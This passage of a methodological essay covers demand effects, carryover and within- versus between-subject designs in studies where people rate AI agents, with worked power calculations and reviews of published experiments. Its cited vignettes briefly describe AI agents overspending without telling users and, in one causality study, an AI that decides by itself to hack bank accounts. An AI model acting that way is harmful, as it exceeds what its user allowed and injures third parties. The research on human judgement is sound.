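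Once researchers identify the defiers, they can correct the range. For the lower limit, they combine the scores compliers give when asked for lower scores with the scores defiers give when asked for higher ones. For the upper limit, they do the reverse. Suppose 90% of raters comply, giving the honest agent an average of 4.88 when asked for lower scores and 5.12 when asked for higher ones. The other 10% defy the requests, giving it an average of 5.08 when asked for lower scores and 4.92 when asked for higher ones. The uncorrected range is 4.90 to 5.10, and the corrected range is about 4.88 to 5.12. If the silent agent's range widens by the same amount, the effect lies between about 0.07 and 0.53.

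### How many raters bounding needs

These averages also have sampling error. With 200 raters in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5, the lower limit of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.15, so the true effect could still be negative. A researcher who only wants to test the sign of the effect can save money by recruiting just two groups. One group scores the honest agent after a request for lower scores, and the other scores the silent agent after a request for higher scores. This design would still need about 7,065 raters in total to have 80% power to distinguish a difference of 0.1 from zero.

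Winichakul and colleagues use this design to test whether an ill-intentioned researcher could make a real effect disappear. They also reverse the requests to see whether such a researcher could create an effect where none exists. If an AI developer claims that users don't care about disclosure, demand may have hidden a real effect.

Bounding can also be used to compare formats, but inferring more demand from a larger gap between L and H requires a third assumption, *monotone sensitivity*, that people who respond more to explicit requests also respond more to the study's own cues. De Quidt and colleagues show that this holds when settings differ only in how much people want to please, but not generally when they differ in what people believe. Raters who see one travel agent and raters who see both probably do have different beliefs about the study. Those who see both may already be so sure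 of the hypothesis that a request adds little, so the gap could be small even if the demand effect is large.

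## How large are demand effects, and does the format matter?

Online survey-takers who learn what a researcher expects to find usually change their answers by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and often by too little to detect. Asking them to answer a particular way as a favour can change their answers several times as much. On the travel agent's scale, 0.2 standard deviations is 0.30 points, as large as the whole effect of disclosure in the running example. A demand effect that would matter little in a study of a large effect could therefore seriously distort a study of a small one. Showing raters both versions probably helps them guess the hypothesis, but there is little evidence that it changes their answers much.

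### When people learn the hypothesis

The largest survey test of demand effects is by Mummolo and Peterson, who repeated five published political-science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed free speech. In another, people said whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, which was described as either a democracy or not. The other three were about welfare recipients, job applicants and the choice of news stories.

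None of the effects reliably grew when researchers told people the hypothesis. In the one borderline result, people who knew that the researchers expected them to choose news from outlets friendly to their party became less likely to do so, but this didn't happen again in a second survey.

On Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, a bonus of $0.25 for supporting the hypothesis increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5 points, though the second increase was borderline significant. The same bonus had no detectable effect in two samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

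In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues recorded people's beliefs about the hypothesis as well as their answers. They recruited 2,252 people on Prolific for three experiments:

- People divided $1 between themselves and a stranger.
- People imagined being a vet who infects animals for medical research, and decided whether to quit.
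- People rated how warmly they felt towards others who shared their politics, before and after a politician's photograph flashed on the screen for 16 milliseconds. This was almost certainly too short to change anyone's attitude, so any change in the ratings would probably come from what the researchers had said about the images.

In each experiment, one group read that the researchers expected or intended an increase, one read that they expected or intended a decrease, and a control group got no such cue.

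| Experiment | Measure | Cue for an increase | Control | Cue for a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing $1 | Thought the hypothesis was a large gift | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| | Average gift | $0.35 | $0.32 | $0.31 |
| The vet | Thought the hypothesis was quitting | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| | Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Flashed photographs | Thought the hypothesis was more warmth | 60% | 31% | 25% |
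| | Change in warmth (100-point scale) | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.19 |

The cues changed many people's beliefs, but no cued group's answers differed significantly from the control group's. When Woodley and colleagues pooled the experiments, they could rule out an average shift of more than 0.20 standard deviations in either direction.

But "no evidence" is a little too strong. The cues push answers in opposite directions, so comparing the two cued groups with each other is a more sensitive test than comparing each with the control group. In all three experiments, those groups differed in the direction the cues suggested. Combining the published figures gives a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, roughly twice its standard error. That is small, but it would be 0.17 points on the travel agent's scale.

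### When researchers ask for a favour

de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven economic games. With the strong request ("You will do us a favour if..."), people who were asked for higher answers differed from people who were asked for lower ones by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, depending on the game. With the weak request ("We expect that participants..."), the differences were only about 0.1 to 0.3. Woodley and colleagues put the typical figure for the weak request at 0.13, and note that the difference wasn't statistically significant in nine of the eleven games.

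The strong request seems to work by changing people's motives more than their beliefs about what the researchers want. In their *Online Appendix*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth report results from a game in which players decide how much money to return to someone who has trusted them with it. After the weak requests, 67% of those asked for more and 8% of those asked for less thought the researchers wanted large returns, but the two groups' average returns were close (0.40 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1). After the strong requests, beliefs differed much less (39% and 22%), but returns differed much more (0.47 and 0.29).

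Winichakul and colleagues used the same strong request to test whether an ill-intentioned researcher could make well-known effects disappear. None of the expected effects disappeared in any of their three samples, which comprised 236 students, 756 people on MTurk and 732 on Prolific. The students, for example, wanted $3.15 on average to sell a lottery ticket but would pay only $1.86 to buy one. Asking sellers for lower prices and buyers for higher ones reduced this gap from $1.29 to $0.93, which was still clearly above zero. A charity also received $8.62 more per student when the researchers matched donations, and opposing requests reduced that difference to $6.20.

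People normally save about as much when the earlier of two payments comes today as when it comes tomorrow. Opposing requests from the researchers created a significant difference in both online samples, partly because the samples were large enough to detect a small shift.

Here is how far apart opposing cues pushed people's answers, and what the same gap would be on the travel agent's scale.

| Cue and study | Gap in standard deviations | Gap in travel-agent points |
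|---|---|---|
| Favour, de Quidt and colleagues | 0.25–1 | 0.38–1.5 |
| Favour, Winichakul and colleagues, MTurk | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Favour, Winichakul and colleagues, Prolific | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Expectation, de Quidt and colleagues | 0.1–0.3 | 0.15–0.45 |
| Expectation or stated aim, Woodley and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Even the smallest of these gaps is half the size of the 0.30-point effect of disclosure. But these gaps arise when a researcher openly pushes one group's answers up and the other's down. In an ordinary travel-agent study the researcher does neither, so the demand effect should be smaller unless the study's cues are unusually strong. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson likewise conclude in a 2026 review that the potential impact of demand is limited. That is fair for large effects, but I am less confident that it applies to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

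### Why a meta-analysis finds larger effects

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately changed what participants believed about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31).

The participants are part of the reason. Woodley and colleagues report that most of the samples were students who attended in person, and that the effects were smaller in online studies. Students in a laboratory may want to make a good impression on the experimenter, whom participants on Prolific do not see.

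However, the average is not very far from the online results. The variation in effects is more important. For a new study of the same general kind, the meta-analysis predicts an effect anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis and about a fifth exceed half a standard deviation in its favour. A researcher therefore can't correct a travel-agent study by subtracting 0.21, or any other standard figure.

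People may try to counter a hypothesis when they have a stake in the topic. In *The Game Within the Game* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2024), regular players of violent video games played down their own aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to gaming.

### Are online raters just not paying attention?

Another possible explanation for the small effects online is that people who barely read the instructions can't act on a hypothesis, even if they want to.

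Mummolo and Peterson found plenty of inattention, with many people evidently missing or forgetting a hypothesis that had been on their screen minutes earlier. Among people who had received no information about the hypothesis, 33% picked the right one from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis in full raised the share who picked correctly by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other.

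This makes the null results harder to interpret. Suppose telling participants the hypothesis enlarges an effect by 3 percentage points, a change that could easily go undetected in a survey, but makes only 19 more people in every 100 aware of the hypothesis. If the whole change comes from those 19, the effect among them has grown by about 16 points. That figure may be too high, because participants were asked about the hypothesis after the experiment, and some may have known it while answering but forgotten it afterwards.

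The cues in the Prolific experiments changed the beliefs of many more people, with the two cued groups' beliefs differing by 35 to 53 percentage points. If the cues affected only the people whose beliefs they changed, the gap of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 0.25 among those people, or 0.37 points for the travel agent. Fully attentive raters might therefore show a demand effect about twice as large as the published averages.

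Comparisons of attentive and inattentive people give mixed results. De Quidt and colleagues included an attention check in nine tasks. People who passed it responded significantly more to the strong request in two of those tasks, but there was no clear difference across all nine. With the weak request, there was no clear difference in any task. Woodley and colleagues found no significant difference, but their test was weak. For the cue to give more money, they estimated a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between attentive and inattentive people, with a standard error of 0.33.

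Mummolo and Peterson also studied the many participants who took part in two or more of their experiments. Among those who had correctly guessed the first hypothesis without help, the effect in the next experiment was 6 percentage points larger than among those who had guessed wrongly, with a standard error of 4. If that difference is real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the overall effect from about 18 points to 20 or 21, since 38% of people had guessed correctly. The researchers then took 3 points off each of 40 published effects, and only two lost their statistical significance.

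The bonus results suggest that noticing the hypothesis affects answers mainly when people also have a motive to support it. MTurk workers noticed the hypothesis more often than Qualtrics participants, but acted on it only when they were paid to support it.

### Do these results apply to employed raters?

People who rate AI outputs for a living may have both the attention to notice what a developer wants and a motive to provide it. Woodley and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to help the experimenter because they were anonymous, had little at stake and had no relationship with the experimenter. A rater who has worked for the same developer for a year may have a supervisor, a quality score and a contract to renew. They may also know which behaviour the developer wants to improve in the next model.

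Practice alone doesn't seem to change how sensitive people are to demand. de Quidt and colleagues found no clear difference between people who had completed at least 4,000 tasks on MTurk and those who had completed fewer. Raters' relationship with their employer is a better reason to worry. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants tended to confirm the hypothesis, but this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. A rater who likes the company might therefore be more inclined to help it than one who has just had a pay cut.

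The online estimates come from anonymous survey-takers, so we can only guess how well they apply to employed raters, and they probably understate demand effects in that group. Hiding which reply comes from the new model would stop raters from favouring that model directly, but they could still favour a trait they know the company is promoting, such as telling users about overspending.

Demand effects are also easy to confuse with ordinary compliance. If the guidelines tell raters to mark an agent down for staying silent, a low score means the rater followed them. A developer wants this from a quality check, but it would be a mistake to report the score as the public's opinion of silent agents.

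### Does seeing both versions make demand worse?

Researchers often avoid within-subject formats because they think seeing both versions reveals the hypothesis to raters. This is plausible for the travel agent, where the two versions differ by one sentence and most raters could guess which one is expected to score higher. A rater who sees both can also produce the whole expected difference alone, by scoring one higher than the other.

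Awareness is only one part of a demand effect, though. Suppose a share *a* of raters know the hypothesis, and a share *w* of those want to support it. Each of these helpers moves the disclosed version up by *m* points, or the undisclosed version down by *m* points, or both if they see both. In either format, the bias is then

2 × a × w × m

If 10% of the raters who know the hypothesis want to help, and each moves a score by half a point, raising the share who know it from 33% to 90% increases the bias from 0.03 points to 0.09. If nobody wants to help, knowing the hypothesis makes no difference. The 33% is Mummolo and Peterson's figure for uninformed participants, but the 90% is invented. None of the experiments described here compared how often people guess the hypothesis in the two formats.

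In between-subject formats, too, people's beliefs about what the researchers want can depend on their condition. In one of de Quidt and colleagues' tasks, people saw only their own rate of pay for effort. Among those who received no bonus, 73% thought the researchers wanted high effort, compared with 89% of those who received one cent per 100 points.

Several experiments come close to testing whether a format that reveals the hypothesis also changes the answers. In Mummolo and Peterson's news experiment, people chose between two stories shown side by side, each with a headline and an outlet's name. This is joint evaluation with only two features to compare. Some people also read the full hypothesis, but this didn't increase the effect. The people who saw the flashed photographs rated their feelings twice, with an obvious reason to change their rating in between, and on average they hardly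 changed it. Winichakul and colleagues had every participant make both decisions in each pair and still found only small responses to a strong request.

These experiments don't settle the question, because participants may have had firm views that a hint couldn't shift. People have had longer to decide how they feel about their own political party than about an AI agent that books hotels. In the photograph experiment, most participants also thought the images wouldn't affect anyone, and they may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier rating.

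A direct request can change a person's second answer. De Quidt and colleagues measured this change in the experiment they used to look for defiers, in which people decided before and after a strong request. The table compares the results with those from experiments in which separate groups received the requests. Each range runs from the average answer after a request for less to the average after a request for more.

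| Decision (scale from 0 to 1) | Separate groups | Same people, before and after a request |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested in a gamble | 0.37–0.55 | 0.32–0.56 |
| Amount given to a stranger | 0.25–0.43 | 0.19–0.38 |

The range for the gamble was 38% wider when people had already made the decision once, and this difference is about twice its standard error. For gifts, the range was only 5% wider, which could easily be chance. The range may have been wider because a request to invest "more than you normally would" is easier to follow when you have just seen what you normally do. But the results come from separate experiments, so the format may not be the cause.

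The meta-analysis points in the opposite direction. Woodley and colleagues report that demand effects were larger when different people received different cues than when the same people received more than one. Both comparisons are limited as evidence about the travel-agent study because they varied what the researcher said to each person, not whether the person saw one agent or two. A rater who reads about both agents has to infer the researcher's wishes from the stories, which is much weaker pressure than a request for a favour.

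### Could a smaller effect also come from demand?

If raters help to confirm a hypothesis, the effect should be larger when they see both versions. Yet effects in repeated-measures surveys are mostly smaller, by about 20% on average. This is good evidence against a large demand effect in those surveys, but it doesn't show there was none. For example, in the travel-agent study, consistency pressure could lower the effect by 0.09 points while demand raised it by 0.03. The researcher would see only a drop from 0.30 to 0.24 and find no sign of demand.

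Demand can also shrink an effect if raters think the researcher is hoping for equal answers. Someone who is asked about both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may suspect that the researcher is testing their consistency. Raters are less likely to suspect this when they compare the two travel agents, because most people would expect honesty to make a difference.

Demand is more likely to shrink the within-subject effect when raters judge an AI manager and a human manager who made the same decision. Some raters will assume the study is about prejudice against machines and give both managers the same score to show they have none. A researcher who expects demand only to inflate effects would take the resulting small difference as a sign that the raters were candid.

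## How can one study combine the formats?

Researchers seldom have to choose only one format. If every rater judges both versions of the travel-agent story in random order, the first answers form a between-subject experiment and all the answers form a within-subject one. Liu and Zhang generally recommend collecting the second answer even when its benefit is unknown in advance, because researchers can always analyse the first answers alone. This works only if the order is random, because if everyone starts with the undisclosed version, the first answers include no judgements of the disclosed version for comparison.

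### One study with 600 raters

Suppose 400 raters judge both versions, half in each order. Another 200 judge only one version, with half assigned the disclosed version and half the other. As before, scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, a rater's two scores correlate at 0.5, and the true effect of disclosure is 0.30 points. If there is no carryover gap, the study would give these estimates.

| Estimate | Answers used | Standard error | Power |
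|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, from the 400 who judged both | 800 | 0.075 | 98% |
| First answers from all 600 | 600 | 0.122 | 69% |
| The 200 who judged one version | 200 | 0.212 | 29% |

Comparing against the 200 raters who each judged only one version seems like a natural way to check for carryover. Clifford and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test for bias, as did Jordan and colleagues.

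With 200 raters, the check is far too weak. The difference between the pooled estimate and the separate group's estimate has a standard error of 0.225 points, so the check has 80% power only if the two differ by about 0.63 points, twice the effect of disclosure. Only half of a carryover gap enters the pooled estimate, so the gap itself would have to be about 1.26 points. If carryover wiped out the effect completely, so that the pooled estimate averaged zero and the separate group's averaged 0.30, the check would still miss the difference in about 73% of studies.

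Enlarging the separate group isn't practical either, because detecting a 20% attenuation (0.06 points here) would take about 19,600 single-version raters, even if the pooled estimate had no error.

If carryover is the only worry, showing all 600 raters both versions is better than the split study. The first answers are as precise as before, and the pooled estimate's standard error falls to 0.061. Comparing first and second answers can then detect a carryover gap as small as about 0.59 points, compared with 0.63 for the split study when it uses all its answers as efficiently as possible.

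A separate group is more useful when raters know that a second story is coming. If the consent form mentions two stories, people may be cautious with their first score in case the next agent is worse. The researcher can check for this by comparing the average first score of the 400 with the average score of the 200. This comparison can detect a shift of about 0.36 points.

It also helps with linked questions. Suppose the 400 raters answer "Should the agent have asked first?" straight after their first acceptability score. To test whether giving that score changes their answers, the researcher can ask 200 other raters only the permission question, about the undisclosed version, and compare them with the 200 who began with that version. If about 70% say yes, the comparison can detect a difference of about 13 percentage points. But asking about permission between the two acceptability scores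 may alter the second score. A researcher who cares mainly about disclosure should save the permission question until raters have scored both versions, although the answers will then come from people who have seen both.

### A model for the answers

One regression gives both the first-answer estimate and the pooled one:

score = β₀ + β₁ × disclosed + β₂ × second + β₃ × disclosed × second + error

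The variable "disclosed" is 1 for the disclosed version and 0 for the other, and "second" is 1 for a rater's second answer and 0 for the first. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed version | 4.50 | 4.34 |
| Undisclosed version | 4.20 | 4.16 |

The effect is β₁ = 0.30 among first answers and β₁ + β₃ = 0.18 among second answers. The pooled estimate is β₁ + β₃/2 = 0.24, and β₃ = −0.12 estimates the carryover gap.

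Many researchers use a simpler model that includes only the condition. Like the paired comparison, it needs equal numbers of raters in each order. Liu and Zhang took the data from the experiment about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" and duplicated everyone in one of the two orders, so that order had twice as many people as the other. The simpler model's estimate was off by about 3%, and its standard error was about 5% too small. The model that also included position and the interaction matched the correct figures exactly.

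The software also has to treat answers from the same rater as related, which statisticians call *clustering* the errors by rater. If the researcher treated the 800 answers as coming from 800 people, the pooled standard error would be 0.106 instead of 0.075. The mistake is more dangerous in a between-subject study where each rater judges twenty stories. If a rater's scores on different stories correlate at 0.27, the analysis would understate the uncertainty due to raters by a factor of about two and a half.

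With many stories, the statistical model needs an average score and a disclosure effect for each story, with the disclosure effects varying around the overall effect. Researchers often include the story averages but omit the varying effects, so the results apply only to the stories in the study. In the earlier example with twenty stories, this omission leaves a component of 0.067 points out of the standard error.

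### Spreading stories over raters

Suppose a researcher has three stories, in which an AI agent overspends on a trip, deletes a photo album, or sends a message to the wrong colleague. Each story has three versions, in which the agent tells the user at once, a week later, or never. Nine combinations are too many for one sitting if each story is long, and reading the same story three times would make the study's purpose obvious. The researcher can instead divide the raters into three groups at random.

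| | Overspent trip | Deleted album | Misdirected message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Told at once | Told a week later | Never told |
| Group 2 | Told a week later | Never told | Told at once |
| Group 3 | Never told | Told at once | Told a week later |

Researchers call this a *Latin square* because each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. Every rater reads each story once and sees each condition once. If the researcher also shuffles the stories for each rater, the conditions spread evenly over first, second and third place.

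The square works well for estimating average effects but poorly for estimating individual ones. When someone in group 1 scores "told at once" above "never told", they are also comparing a story about a trip with one about a message. The differences between stories cancel only in the average over all three groups.

Naito and Shirado had 303 people make choices with no prediction, a human expert's prediction or an AI's, and used a Latin square to match these conditions with scenarios. The scenarios, shown in random order, were about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. People gave up a sure benefit in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

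Those figures combine answers from all three positions in the order. Using only each participant's first scenario would give a between-subject comparison with about 101 people per condition. If the true shares match the reported ones, that comparison would have about 85% power to detect the difference between the AI and no-prediction conditions, but only about 33% power to detect the difference between the AI and human-expert conditions. So the main result could probably be shown with the first answers alone, but the finding that human experts have more influence than AI depends on including the later ones.

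The wording also made carryover possible. In the job-interview scenario without a predictor, participants still read that the company's decision was "based on this prediction". Someone who had just read about an AI predictor could easily assume there was one here too, and shuffling the scenarios doesn't prevent that.

Larger pools need a looser arrangement, such as random sampling within categories. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), researchers had 45 tasks that people might delegate to an AI, and each participant judged one random task from each of nine domains. If the domains are equal in size, each task reached about a fifth of the participants. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, every participant rated all 12 combinations of four situations and three types of agent, on three statements each. This gives 36 ratings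 per person and a full set of comparisons, but people read each situation three times with only small changes, so they almost certainly noticed that the study was about the type of agent. With a square, each person would rate only four combinations, and the researchers would need three times as many people to get the same number of answers.

### What recent designs left open

Chow and colleagues randomised most of the story order in their study of office workers, but everyone began with a warm-up story in which they had done a task without AI, then read one in which they had used it. For most participants, another story without AI came at a random point among the remaining eight. Participants were less willing to ask a colleague for help in the stories where they had used AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

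The researchers included a story's position in their model and found that ratings fell by only 0.009 points per story, which wasn't significant. Stories without AI came about two places earlier on average, so a steady decline of that size would account for only about 0.02 points of the difference. But the model assumes a steady change, so it would miss an effect limited to the first story a person read. Slightly more than half of the ratings without AI were for that first story, and none of the ratings with AI were. If people rated the first story nearly half a point higher, that alone would produce the result.

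There is no strong reason to expect such a jump. People tend to start near the middle of a scale. These scores averaged well above the midpoint, so that habit would have lowered the first scores and made AI look less harmful. The researchers could check by dropping everyone's first two stories, which would still leave about 228 ratings without AI.

A study can deliberately use a fixed order, giving everyone the same item first and then splitting them into groups. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked 800 people in the UK about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Everyone first judged an ambiguous threat. About half then read an explicit nuclear threat that left the decision to launch with Putin, and the rest read one that handed it to an AI system. Those who read the AI version thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely. This comparison is between-subject,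 and any carryover from the ambiguous threat is plausibly similar in the two groups because everyone had read it.

The comparison with the ambiguous threat is less reliable. The share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56% after an explicit threat, but they always read the explicit threat second. Part of the rise could come from answering the same questions again, or from being told that a different version was coming. Schwartz and Horowitz correctly point out that pressure to answer consistently would make the rise smaller, but a wish to help the researchers would make it larger. A small group that read the ambiguous threat twice would have shown how much answers change through repetition alone.

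They changed the design for 117 Members of Parliament, who judged the ambiguous threat and then both explicit ones in random order. Showing each MP only one explicit threat would have left fewer than 60 per group.

Researchers can also measure carryover directly by ending the study with the same task for everyone. In an experiment in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), participants first evaluated a simulated AI model on 40 images. The model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the participant's group. After a supposed update, all participants evaluated the same 40 images in the same order, with the model right 60% of the time. A systematic difference between the groups in the second session could come only from the first. In the travel-agent study, everyone could finish with the same story about a different agent. Since this comparison is between-subject,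 detecting a shift of 0.30 points would again take 785 raters.

A mixed design can also have each participant judge several actors in one story. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that hacks bank accounts. How much the AI decided for itself varied from participant to participant, but every participant rated both the AI and its user from 0 to 100 for causing the harm. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user scored 51 and the AI 80.

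The effect of the AI's independence is a between-subject result, while the comparison of AI and user is a joint evaluation. A later experiment suggests that the other actors in the story affect each score. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, the user's score fell from 51 to 25 in the version where the AI chose to hack, although the user had done nothing different. Nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

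The two samples were recruited separately, with average ages of 38 and 45, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a story. Age is unlikely to explain the lower score, because the user's score didn't fall in the version where the user ordered the hacking. But the researchers can't tell whether the additional characters or the extra rating questions lowered the score. They could test this by having another group read the new story and rate only the user.

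When expert raters are scarce, researchers can pair scores by item instead of by rater. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) had an AI and practising audiologists handle the same 58 simulated hearing cases. Two of four raters scored each consultation without knowing whether the AI or an audiologist had conducted it. The AI scored higher in every case, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale.

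Comparing the AI's and the humans' scores within each case stops an easy case from favouring one side. It made little difference to precision here, because the published standard deviations imply that the two sides' scores on the same case correlated at only about 0.1. It also doesn't make up for having only four raters. The difference in scores is large enough that the ranking is hardly in doubt, but four raters are too few to show how much other audiologists' judgements would vary.

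### What to decide before collecting answers

A combined study produces several defensible estimates, which makes it easy to report whichever looks best. The researcher should therefore name the primary estimate in a *preregistration*, a dated plan published before the data come in. For the 600-rater study, the researcher might make the pooled estimate primary and commit to reporting the first-answer estimate beside it, whatever the result. The researcher shouldn't use a test for carryover to choose between them.

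The plan should also state how large a carryover gap is plausible, because this determines whether pooling is worthwhile. Suppose the pooled estimate is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.45. If the gap could be anything from −0.15 to +0.15 points, the corrected estimate could be up to 0.075 higher or lower, and the interval widens to 0.08 to 0.52. If the first answers alone gave the same estimate, their interval would be 0.06 to 0.54, without any assumption about carryover. Adding the second answers therefore narrows the interval only slightly, and if the plausible gap extended beyond about 0.19 points in either direction, the first answers alone would give the narrower interval.

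A researcher who can rule out one direction for the gap keeps more of the benefit. If earlier surveys make attenuation plausible and exaggeration unlikely, the gap might lie between −0.15 and 0. The interval would then be 0.15 to 0.52, and the evidence that disclosure helps would be as strong as it was before the correction. A researcher who had already seen the results would be tempted to accept this argument.

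The plan should also specify which question comes first, which questions the researcher will shuffle, and whether the order stays the same throughout for each rater.

Exclusion rules need particular care if they depend on anything that happens after a rater has seen a condition. Chow and colleagues dropped ratings that took less than ten seconds. This removed 15 ratings of stories with AI and one of a story without it, far too few to affect the result. But the stories without AI were shorter, so a careful reader was more likely to take less than ten seconds on them. In the travel-agent study, an attention check that asks whether the agent mentioned the overspending could remove more people from one version than from the other. A check placed before the first story avoids this. The plan should also keep the first answers of raters who leave before the second version.

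### Matching the question to the format

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| How people react to a version they meet on its own | One version per rater, or first answers only |
| How much disclosure matters on average across situations | Many stories with one question each, and the condition randomised separately for each story |
| How much disclosure matters in one particular story, when raters are scarce | Both versions in random order, with pooled answers |
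| Which of two versions a developer should release | Both versions side by side |
| How divided people are about a case | Few stories, with many raters on each |
| Which raters care most about disclosure | Both versions for each rater, plus a group that scores one version twice |
| Whether people who find an agent dishonest also find it unacceptable | A linked sequence, plus a group that answers only the later question |
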